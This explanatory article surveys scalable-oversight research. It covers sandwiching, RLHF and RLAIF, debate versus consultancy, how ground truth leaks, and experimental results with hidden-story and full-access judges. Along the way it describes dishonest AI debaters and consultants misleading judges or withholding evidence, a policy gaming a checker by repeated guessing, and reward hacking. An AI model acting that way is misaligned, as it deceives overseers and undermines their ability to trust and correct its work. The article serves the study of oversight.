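# Who Gets the Ground Truth in Oversight Training Setups

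## What counts as ground truth, and who can hold it?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. Developers train language models partly by scoring their outputs, so the supervisor has to be able to tell good work from bad. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton separate crisp tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can verify success, from fuzzy ones such as open-ended research, where no program can. Most work is partly fuzzy. A coding assistant, for example, should write code that is maintainable as well as passing its tests. A single attempt at a long task can also run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), too many for a person to check quickly enough for training.

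To test whether an oversight method leads to correct verdicts, a researcher needs to know the correct verdicts. Researchers therefore use questions that already have answers, such as exam questions or competition mathematics, and withhold the answers from some participants to imitate a situation in which nobody has them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the post of the same name, is explicit about this pretence. It uses mathematics problems with known answers but, apart from one comparison run, keeps the answers out of training, because anyone who had such answers for a real task would simply train on them.

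Ground truth in an experiment is the answer or verdict that the experimenter treats as correct, set by dataset labels, an answer checker or a test suite. It can differ from truth in the everyday sense. Kenton and colleagues (2026) count a solution as correct if its final answer matches, even if the reasoning is flawed. The labels may also come from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), humans labelled 15 of the benchmark's 54 directories, and a model calibrated against humans labelled the other 39. A good score on most of that benchmark therefore means agreement with another model. The authors admit that they argue against this arrangement elsewhere in the paper, but say the alternative was to have no benchmark.

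### Sandwiching

The usual justification for experimenting on questions with known answers comes from Ajeya Cotra's essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra proposed to "sandwich" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable, and to look for ways of helping the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned this into an experimental design, using Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has absorbed a great deal of medical research, but also much outdated or mistaken writing. Non-clinicians try to get only appropriate advice from it without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. Clinicians take part only at the end, when they grade the result. *Steering LLMs via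 Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to non-experts who direct a model to build software and could not review the finished code.

Banning expert help makes the exercise informative. In the comments under the essay, Cotra endorsed a strict version of the ban, in which training uses neither experts nor any data from them. Another commenter worried that the problem might be too easy, since one could fine-tune the model (train it further) on a corpus of expert medical advice. That might well improve the model's advice, but researchers would not learn how to supervise a model on questions for which no such corpus exists.

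Bowman and colleagues ran a relaxed version that used dataset labels instead of experts. Their participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions per task while chatting with an unreliable assistant. One task used exam questions on specialised subjects from MMLU. The other used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and gave participants five minutes for a story of about 5,000 words. On MMLU, participants alone got 57% right, the model alone at best 66%, and participants with the model 75%. On QuALITY, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. Published estimates of expert accuracy are 90% on MMLU and 93.5% on QuALITY, so the model's help closed only part of the gap.

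This experiment has a limitation, which its authors point out. The interface revealed the correct answer after every question so that participants could see which strategies worked, but a real overseer has to decide whether a method is reliable without anyone confirming it. Participants seem to have learned little from the answers, though, as their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second half of the assisted work.

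Sandwiching also cannot show whether a method keeps working once the model surpasses the best experts. Cotra starts by assuming that techniques that succeed across several domains and levels of human ability will keep working, provided the experts' knowledge never went into the tools. That seems reasonable for a model slightly better than the best humans, which is the case Cotra describes, but the assumption gets weaker as models improve beyond that.

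### The parties and the training methods

Many later experiments also use models as overseers, which is cheaper and faster. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses weaker language models in place of the non-experts and dataset labels in place of the experts. In these setups, the policy is the model whose outputs researchers train or evaluate. The judge, a person or a model, gives the verdict that becomes the score or reward. A critic points out flaws in the policy's output to the judge. The overseer is the judge together with its critics, tools and procedures. The experimenter runs the study and holds the labels used to measure success.

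Training methods differ mostly in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes indirectly from people. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first had contractors write example responses for the language model to imitate. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs, and a separate reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to score well with the reward model. This process requires people's preferences but not a correct answer.

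Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a model as the judge. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model choose the better of two responses according to a short list of written principles, in place of human labels for harmlessness. Kenton and colleagues (2026) use a simpler form, in which the judge's verdict on a solution is itself the reward. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named, replaces the reward model with a verification function, so ground truth sets the reward directly. As *DéjàQ* (2026) describes it, the function checks a mathematical answer against the known one, or runs a program against a test suite, and returns 1 or 0.

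Debate aims to get better verdicts from a judge who doesn't have the ground truth. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which the paper treats as an empirical question.

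Consultancy, the standard baseline for debate, removes the opponent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had a single expert argue for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which the adviser may be lying and the judge cannot tell.

### Four things to divide

Labels are the obvious thing to give or withhold, but a party can also gain an advantage from source material, environment feedback or tools.

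Source material is whatever text or data the question is about. Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a short story and showed the judge only their arguments and short quotations that software certified as verbatim. The certification matters because, as Irving and colleagues note, debate works only if the evidence an agent reveals cannot be a lie. Two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this line of work, calls the person who has not read the story a "blind judge" and describes the setting as a proxy for a non-expert, used because repeatable sandwiching tests are hard to devise.

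Environment feedback is the output from running the policy's work, such as an error message or a failed test. The same test suite can be ground truth when the experimenter runs it and environment feedback when the policy is allowed to run it. Tools are aids such as a calculator. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave the arguing agent, but not the judge, a calculator for grade-school arithmetic problems.

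Hiding the story creates an information asymmetry, in which one party can read something another cannot. In a capability gap, everyone sees the same material but one party makes better use of it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) argue that superhuman systems will eventually differ from people not only in information but also in reasoning and many other abilities, so an experiment that only hides a text models one rather artificial kind of weakness.

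### Five stages at which access matters

Knowing that a judge "has no labels" is not enough, because a party may lack the answers at one point in a project and benefit from them at another.

1. Training the overseer. The experimenter can use labels to train a judge or critic before it supervises anything. Kenton and colleagues (2026) did this in a side experiment, rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict.
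2. Training the policy. Under RLVR the reward depends on labels. Under RLAIF and debate it need not.
3. Choosing settings and checkpoints. A training run leaves behind a series of saved models, or checkpoints, and someone picks one. If performance peaks and then declines, only a person with labels can find the peak.
4. Final measurement. This is where the experimenter's labels belong in every design.
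5. Deployment. In the original debate proposal the agent only has to state its answer at this point, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise keep the policy's first response and discard the critic. Elsewhere an overseer remains. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which has the structure of consultancy.

It is easiest to use labels without noticing when choosing settings. Brown-Cohen and Kenton limited the length of the critic's visible output after accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs, which only someone with the answers could have seen. The critic was also winning almost every debate in those runs, though, and that would have aroused suspicion without any labels. The sandwiching design has a similar feedback loop, in which researchers try a technique, get the experts' verdict and try again. Bowman and colleagues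 therefore set the goal of finding a technique that works on the first attempt, without the experts' verdict to correct it.

### One problem, five allocations

Suppose the policy is asked how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, and it submits a confident solution ending in 301. The correct answer is 400. Of the 999 candidates, 499 are even and 199 are multiples of 5. Subtracting both groups gives 301, but this removes the 99 multiples of 10 twice. The experimenter knows the correct answer in every row below.

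| Who else has the answer | What happens | What a good score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The judge reads the solution and any critique, then decides | The overseer can reach correct verdicts without the answer, provided the judge could not have done so alone |
| The judge | The judge compares the last line with 400 | The judge can match answers, and the policy can learn from correct rewards |
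| The critic | The critic knows 301 is wrong and must persuade a judge who does not | The judge can recognise a sound objection from an informed critic; whether a critic could find the error unaided stays open |
| The policy, by running the checker | The policy submits answers until one passes | The policy can find an answer the checker accepts, perhaps by guessing |
| Everyone | All parties repeat or confirm 400 | The software works |

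Only the setup in the top row simulates a question that nobody can answer, but the others are still useful. Rewarding the policy based on the known answer gives a ceiling to compare weaker supervision against. For the critic, much depends on how it gets access to the answer. A critic that reads "400" in its instructions doesn't have to find the error itself. Success would be much more informative if the critic were trained with rewards computed from labels and then had to find errors in new problems without them.

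Letting the policy run the checker looks worst in this example because the answer lies between 0 and 999, so a policy that cannot count can find it in at most 1,000 tries. In programming, the same access may faithfully reflect deployment. Programmers run tests, and if the deployed system will have the same tests, a score earned with them is an accurate measure of that system.

### Leaks, and tasks the judge could do alone

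Ground truth leaks when it reaches a party that the design assumes does not have it. Michael and colleagues found that the dishonest debater often takes longer to write a speech, so they waited until both speeches were in before showing the judge either one. They also let each participant judge only one question about any story. Their stories are in the public domain and probably appear in GPT-4's training data. This does no harm when GPT-4 debates, because debaters are supposed to know the text, but it would undermine an experiment with GPT-4 as the blind judge.

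A system may have a way to get the ground truth and not use it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) offers a scheme for reviewing test runs that records separately whether the benchmark left a shortcut open, whether the system ignored it, found it by accident or exploited it, and whether the score still supports the claim about capability. Oversight experiments could use the same distinctions, since a judge may have seen a story in training and remember nothing of it.

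The other failure can happen without a leak. If the judge could already do the task alone, correct verdicts after a debate are no evidence for debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked their judges for an answer both before and after the debate. With GPT-5.2 as judge, accuracy in one condition rose only from 85% to 90%. The problem was smaller for Michael and colleagues, because in 91% of their debates the judge's opening estimate lay between 45% and 55%, close to a coin toss between the two answers. Bowman and colleagues excluded two human participants who beat the model's best result unassisted. That choice is defensible, but it also removes cases in which the model's help might have been useless.

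Where the policy writes its own solution, researchers often have the judge model attempt the problems itself. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that, for one pairing on visual logic puzzles, the debater solved 62.5% alone and the judge 12.5%. The gap was much narrower for a pairing on programming problems, at 73.7% against 65.2%. The judge in Kenton and colleagues (2026) could solve about two thirds of the mathematics problems by itself, so it could often check the policy without a critic. A judge's solving accuracy is an imperfect guide to how well it judges, because it may recognise a wrong answer to a problem it could not have solved. Elasky and colleagues also include a closer comparison, in which the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer but no arguments for or against it.

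A judge can also score well because the agent happens to be honest. Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the agent chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. Their model chose to argue for the correct answer on more than 90% of a sample of arithmetic problems, so this judge would be right equally often without providing any oversight. They propose measuring the agent's incentive to be truthful instead. This is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the true answer after an agent has argued for it, minus the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the false answer after an agent has argued for that one. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

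## Does debate help a judge who cannot see the evidence?

The surest way to stop a judge from doing a task alone is to hide the material the task is about. Most of the early debate experiments used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and hid the story from the judge. In every experiment that measured both, judges got more answers right after a debate than with only the question. It is harder to say what the debate contributed, because a debater who merely points to the right paragraph would also help a judge who has not read the story.

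### How the design works

QuALITY suits this purpose because its harder questions are difficult to answer by skimming. On these questions, most people who had 45 seconds with the story answered wrong, while everyone who had unlimited time answered right. The stories are mostly old science fiction, so general knowledge doesn't help much.

1. The experimenter cuts the four options to two: the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers found most tempting.
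2. Two debaters read the story. The judge gets only the question and the two options.
3. The experimenter assigns each debater an option, so one of them always argues for the correct answer.
4. The debaters write opening speeches without seeing each other's, and in most versions they then reply to one another. Software checks their quotations against the story.
5. The judge picks an answer, and the experimenter compares it with the dataset's label.

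The debaters can read the story but aren't told which answer is correct. Carro and colleagues describe such designs as giving debaters privileged access to the correct answers, which is slightly too strong, since debaters still have to work out the right answer from the text. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) recommend giving both debaters the same instructions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. A model that knows it is on the wrong side tends to concede, and the judge then scores well for reasons unrelated to oversight.

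### What the quotation checker certifies

Khan and colleagues used a simple program to check quotations. When a debater marks a passage as a quotation, the program strips the punctuation from the passage and the story, converts both to lower case and looks for an exact match. If it finds one, the judge sees the quotation marked as verified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations.

This gives the judge a small piece of ground truth. The judge knows that certain words occur in the story without having to believe either debater. The design depends on this because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater with the wrong answer could otherwise invent a different story in which that answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

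But the match only shows that the words occur, not that they support the claim. The quotation "the captain was guilty" would pass even if the full sentence were "Nobody believed the captain was guilty". Untrimmed quotations can also mislead. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an example about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both writers cited the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The line is in the story, but, as one of the writers objected, there are no bounty hunters in it.

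A match also reveals nothing about what a debater has left out. For that the judge depends on the opponent.

Experimenters usually also limit how much debaters can quote, because otherwise the debaters might reveal the whole story. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 250 quoted characters per speech, so a round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story.

### Two null results with a story that judges could skim

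The first experiments in this line limited access to the story without hiding it completely. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to choose an answer with the story in front of them. In one condition they had only the story. A second added up to three short excerpts in favour of each answer, chosen by a writer who knew the whole story. A third also included the writer's argument for each answer.

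Excerpts helped the workers answer correctly, but adding arguments did not help further. For about half the questions, the wrong option was one that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, the workers got 68.0% right with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. In a survey, nearly a quarter of the respondents said they had decided to ignore the arguments, often because they had found them misleading.

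The two-turn study added written counter-arguments because debate might only work when each side answers the other. It also used better judges, 16 people who had done well in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and excerpts, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

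These results are null for arguments but not for evidence. They also don't show whether the arguments were useless in themselves or only to someone who could search the story for five minutes.

### Human debaters and a fully hidden story

Michael and colleagues did not give the judge the story at all. They also let the judge question the debaters and decide when to stop. Of their 19 participants, 12 were members of New York University's debate team. Judges were 84% accurate with debate and 74% accurate with consultancy, the baseline without an opponent.

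How much debate could improve judges' accuracy depends on how accurate they are with none of the story and with all of it. Michael and colleagues tested neither. The judges' opening estimates were nearly all close to 50%, which serves as a floor. For a ceiling, the researchers asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether the official answer was right, and from their doubts estimated that about 92.5% accuracy was attainable.

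The judges' scores were less favorable than their accuracies. Each score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge prolonged the session. A judge who stopped immediately and answered 50-50 would score −1. The average was −0.89 for human debate, which is better than that baseline, and −1.24 for human consultancy, which is worse.

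When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as the humans did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

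### A judge trained on known answers

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained the judge on a large set of 1,586 labelled questions, which the earlier judges did not have. Both judge and debater were versions of Claude 2. The debater wrote one speech for each answer without seeing the opposing speech, and its reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured its side. The judge learned to predict the correct answer from the question and the two speeches.

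On 500 other questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. To check whether the judge had merely learned what correct answers in QuALITY tend to look like, Radhakrishnan trained a second, "blind" judge on the same questions and labels but without the speeches. Its accuracy went from 67.2% to 67.0%, so the gap between the two judges grew from about 6 points to about 11. The first judge had evidently learned something about reading debates from the labels.

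This control is the most useful part of the experiment, and other studies that train a judge on labels would benefit from including it. It also shows that 50% can be the wrong baseline. A model with no access to the story answered two thirds of these questions correctly, perhaps because the wording of the options hints at the answer or because some of the stories were in its training data.

The test used the same kind of question the judge was trained on. The update proposes a harder test that involves training a judge on several tasks, freezing it, and testing it on a new one.

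Labels also helped in a small trial by Khan and colleagues. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 569 examples from human debates, each paired with the correct answer, made it a better judge, but training it to reproduce the human judges' reasoning made it worse.

### Persuasive debaters

In their main experiment, Khan and colleagues made as many decisions as possible without labels showing which debater was right. They tuned the debaters' prompts to raise their win rate rather than the judge's accuracy. They chose human judges for agreeing with one another and for the quality of their explanations. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write 16 versions of a speech, and a model that had not read the story picked the most convincing.

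With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, accuracy was 48% with neither the story nor any arguments, 54% with consultancy, 76% with debate and 92.5% with the full text. Human judges got 60% with neither, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. More persuasive debaters made verdicts more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

The comparison with consultancy makes debate look better than it should when the judge is a model. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, note that the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. The figures without the story are a fairer comparison, and they still show a 28-point gain from debate.

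Arnesen and colleagues then trained the debaters. A small open model, Llama 3 8B, debated copies of itself and learned to prefer the speeches that made the judge more confident in its side. For the judge, they fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from the two previous studies. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while similar training for consultants made no difference.

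Arnesen and colleagues stress that these gains required no ground-truth supervision. That is true of the debaters' rewards, but labels had some influence on the judge. Its training data included verdicts from human judges to whom Michael and colleagues had shown the correct answer after every debate, to help them improve.

All the models in these experiments are several generations old, so comparisons within a study are more informative than absolute levels. A dash means the study's main text gives no figure.

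| Study | Judge | Without the story | With debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Human | About 50% (opening estimates) | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2, trained on labels | 67% | 78% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | Human | 60% | 88% | 89% (from the QuALITY paper) |
| Arnesen and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, trained on human verdicts | – | 77% | – |

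One way to summarise a row is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between floor and ceiling that a method covers. For Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo judge, it is (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 63%. For their human judges it is 97%, but this figure is unreliable. The ceiling comes from other people answering a less carefully filtered set of questions, and Khan and colleagues expect the true ceiling to be higher. If the ceiling were 100%, the PGR would be 70%. The human floor is also unreliable because it comes from a separate run with only 24 questions.

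### The retrieval objection

Elasky and colleagues observe that debate's advantage weakens once the judge can see the text. They take this as a sign that some of the gains come from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. If so, we can learn little from these experiments about whether debate helps a judge follow difficult reasoning.

The cited comparison is indirect. Parrish and colleagues' judges could see the story only briefly, and Khan and colleagues' tests without hidden information used other benchmarks, such as the MMLU exam questions. Neither study compares the same debates judged with and without access to the story.

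The hidden-story experiments themselves provide stronger support for the objection. Khan and colleagues tried giving the GPT-4-Turbo judge only the quotations, only the arguments, or both. The judge did worst with arguments alone, as one would expect, since a dishonest debater can then invent evidence. But it did better with quotations alone than with both, so the arguments seem to have helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. Kenton and colleagues (2024) concluded from this result that verified quotations were contributing more to the judge's accuracy than arguments. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment because they are more natural for people to read, though 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

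Rebuttal, which is meant to be central to debate, also made little difference. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were as accurate after debates with one speech per side, which allow no rebuttal, as after debates with two. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges did best after one or two rounds, and letting human judges ask questions did not improve their accuracy. Radhakrishnan's debaters never saw each other's speeches.

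So the objection is largely right about the mechanism, but not every method of fetching quotations works as well as debate. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), yet their judges were less accurate because of what the consultants chose to reveal. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues put the same failure at 74%. A judge who asks a consultant for contrary evidence and receives none cannot tell whether there is none or whether the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence.

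Arnesen and colleagues used two extra baselines to separate the effect of hearing a case for each side from the effect of rebuttal. The judge's accuracy was 68% with an ordinary consultant. It rose to 72% when they averaged the judge's verdicts on two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and to 75% when the judge could read both consultants' speeches together. With debate, it was 77%. Seven of the nine points therefore came from having a case for each side, without any rebuttal. Training against an opponent also seems to have improved the search for evidence, because debaters quoted almost twice as many words after training, whereas consultants quoted fewer.

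### Overseers who cannot read everything

The natural reply to the objection is that finding evidence is a large part of real supervision. Parrish and colleagues chose long stories to represent texts in which a person could find the answer but would need a lot of time. A person reviewing a week of work by an AI agent is in a similar position. The complete log exists, and a program can check quotations from it exactly, but nobody will read it all. If two opposed models can reliably show the reviewer the relevant 3.5%, that is a real improvement in oversight.

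This reply seems right for tasks that leave a trustworthy record. In one respect the experiments even make the judge's task too hard, because a reviewer who doubts a quotation can open the log and read the lines around it, and the blind judge cannot (a later section covers judges who can make only a limited number of such checks). But access to the source may also make debate less useful. The judges in the two null results could look at the story, and once they had the excerpts, they gained nothing from the arguments.

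The reply is much weaker where there is nothing to quote. Kenton and colleagues (2024) doubt that human overseers of stronger systems will have anything like a quotation checker. Khan and colleagues expect debates in other fields to need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics, and point out that a model may have learned things in training that no tool can easily verify. Michael and colleagues similarly note that expert intuition built up from many examples may not reduce to a few citations. There are signs of this problem even in QuALITY. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the debates that human judges decided wrongly.

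The positive results also all come from experiments on short stories, a limitation the speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* acknowledges. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman called for a benchmark hard enough that careful judges with plenty of resources would still need the debaters. The proposed replacement was GPQA, a set of biology, chemistry and physics questions that scientists from other fields find hard even with tens of minutes and a search engine. Many of the questions require difficult concepts and unwritten know-how, so a debater cannot win by finding the right line to quote.

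## Does debate help a judge who can see everything?

When the judge can read everything the debaters can, the debaters have no hidden evidence to reveal, and the benefits of debate are smaller and less reliable. In early experiments, weaker judges did about as well answering alone as they did with debate. In newer experiments, debate clearly helped some pairs of models but not others. The judge seems to gain mainly by adopting the opinion of a critic that is better at spotting wrong answers.

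### The first results, by type of task

Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate with and without hidden text on nine datasets. They used 128 questions from each and reduced every question to one right and one wrong option. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones (Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B). These models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The most useful baseline is the judge answering the question alone.

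| Type of task | What the judge sees | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive (questions about an article) | The question, but not the article | Better for every judge except Gemma 7B, but all four did best when they read the article themselves |
| Closed (exam questions, arithmetic, logic) | Everything the debaters see | Better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
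| Multimodal (questions with images) | Everything the debaters see | No clear difference for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only judge that could read images |

On closed tasks, Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters, so their arguments could add little. For the other two judges, which were between these two in strength, debate had a small benefit or none.

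The researchers also read 24 debates on closed tasks that the strongest judge had decided wrongly. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of those the judge had made its own logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge failed to use the objection. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is partly because developers train models far more to answer questions than to judge debates.

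### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues changed the format to resemble how a developer might assign rewards. The policy writes its own solution to a problem. A critic, another copy of the same model, reads the solution and declares whether it agrees. Both then make speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the policy defends its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, with hidden tests as ground truth, and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, with hidden target grids.

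They scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of approved solutions that really are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same calculation for the verdict "incorrect" gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Macro-F1 penalises a judge that approves everything. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8%. Its F1 is 0.756 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

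In a follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added competition mathematics. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100 for all eight combinations of models and tasks.

| Task | Policy and critic / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
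| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
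| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On logic and code, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three pairings and made no detectable difference for the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing depends on the judge's prompt. In the original prompt, the researchers told the judge to distrust the policy's defence and work through its own check. When they removed those instructions, the consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 77.4 while the debate score barely changed, so the gain fell from 14 points to 7. Some of the original gain evidently came from instructions that lowered the consultancy score.

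On mathematics, debate looks good only in comparison with consultancy, in which the policy defends its own solution. That defence lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points because it made the judge too ready to agree. Compared with a judge that reads only the solution, full debate raised the score by 5 points for the larger Qwen pairing, made almost no difference for gpt-oss, and lowered the score by 5 points for the smaller Qwen pairing. The comparison with the solution-only judge matters more in practice, because a developer who found that consultancy misleads the judge would leave it out.

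Where debate helped on logic and code, it mostly helped judges reject wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. This is useful for training because rewarding wrong solutions trains the policy to use flawed reasoning. Rebuttals added almost nothing. For the three pairings that benefited from debate, the judge gave the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases whether it saw the full debate or only the critic's opening.

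Julian Michael, who led the earlier experiments with human debaters, objected in a comment on the post that F1 favours judges whose verdicts are evenly balanced. Consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often, so debate could score higher even if both sets of verdicts were random. Elasky and colleagues replied that, for the larger Qwen pairing on code, they calculated that random verdicts with the same balance would differ by about 1 point, while the difference they observed was 14. They also reported plain accuracy, which debate raised by 7.6 points for that pairing and by about 11 points for each of the two logic pairings. The gains are real, but F1 makes some of them look larger.

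### When the critique helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of repeating it.

The test of the first condition compared the critic's own verdicts with those of a judge that sees only the solution. The critic was clearly better in the three pairings that benefited. For gpt-oss it was slightly worse, and for the smaller Qwen pairing it was better by only 0.7 points. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, since that was true of all five.

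A further test kept the transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing but used a judge as strong as the policy. This judge scored 80.1 from the solution alone, compared with 66.1 for the weaker judge. It scored 83.7 after a debate, almost the same as the weaker judge did. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore shrank from 14 points to 3. The critic seems to determine how well a judge can score with its help, so a judge already near that level gains little.

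For the second condition, the researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and recorded how often it had done any checking of its own. On a programming problem, for example, a judge can trace the critic's counterexample through the code, or it can accept the critic's claim of a bug and mark the solution wrong. Judges in the three successful pairings checked in 78–100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one, and the smallest Qwen judge also checked less with a critic.

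The evidence for this second condition is weaker. The same two of the five pairings fail both conditions, so the results can't show whether the judge's checking matters separately. The judges that checked may also not have relied on their own work. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. In the follow-up post, Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is probably because problems the critic gets wrong are also harder for the judge, but the researchers suspect that the judge was mostly rubber-stamping.

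If so, the developer could drop the judge and ask the critic directly. A judge is worth having if it can resist a critic that is mistaken or trying to mislead it, and these experiments offer little evidence that it can. The critic was prompted to assess the solution, had no stake in the verdict, and came from the same model family as the judge, so the two may miss the same errors.

### Human judges and weaker AI judges

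Carro and colleagues (2026) compared people and models as judges of the same kind of debate. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement. Judges could rely only on their own knowledge and the debaters' claims, because there was no hidden document or quotation checker.

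Each person judged a single debate, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. Combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to the more confident ones worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not help.

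The improvement for individual judges is less impressive than it looks, because they started below chance. A judge who stopped trusting a false belief and guessed would be right half the time, so only the rise from 50% to 57.6% requires the true side to be more convincing than the false one.
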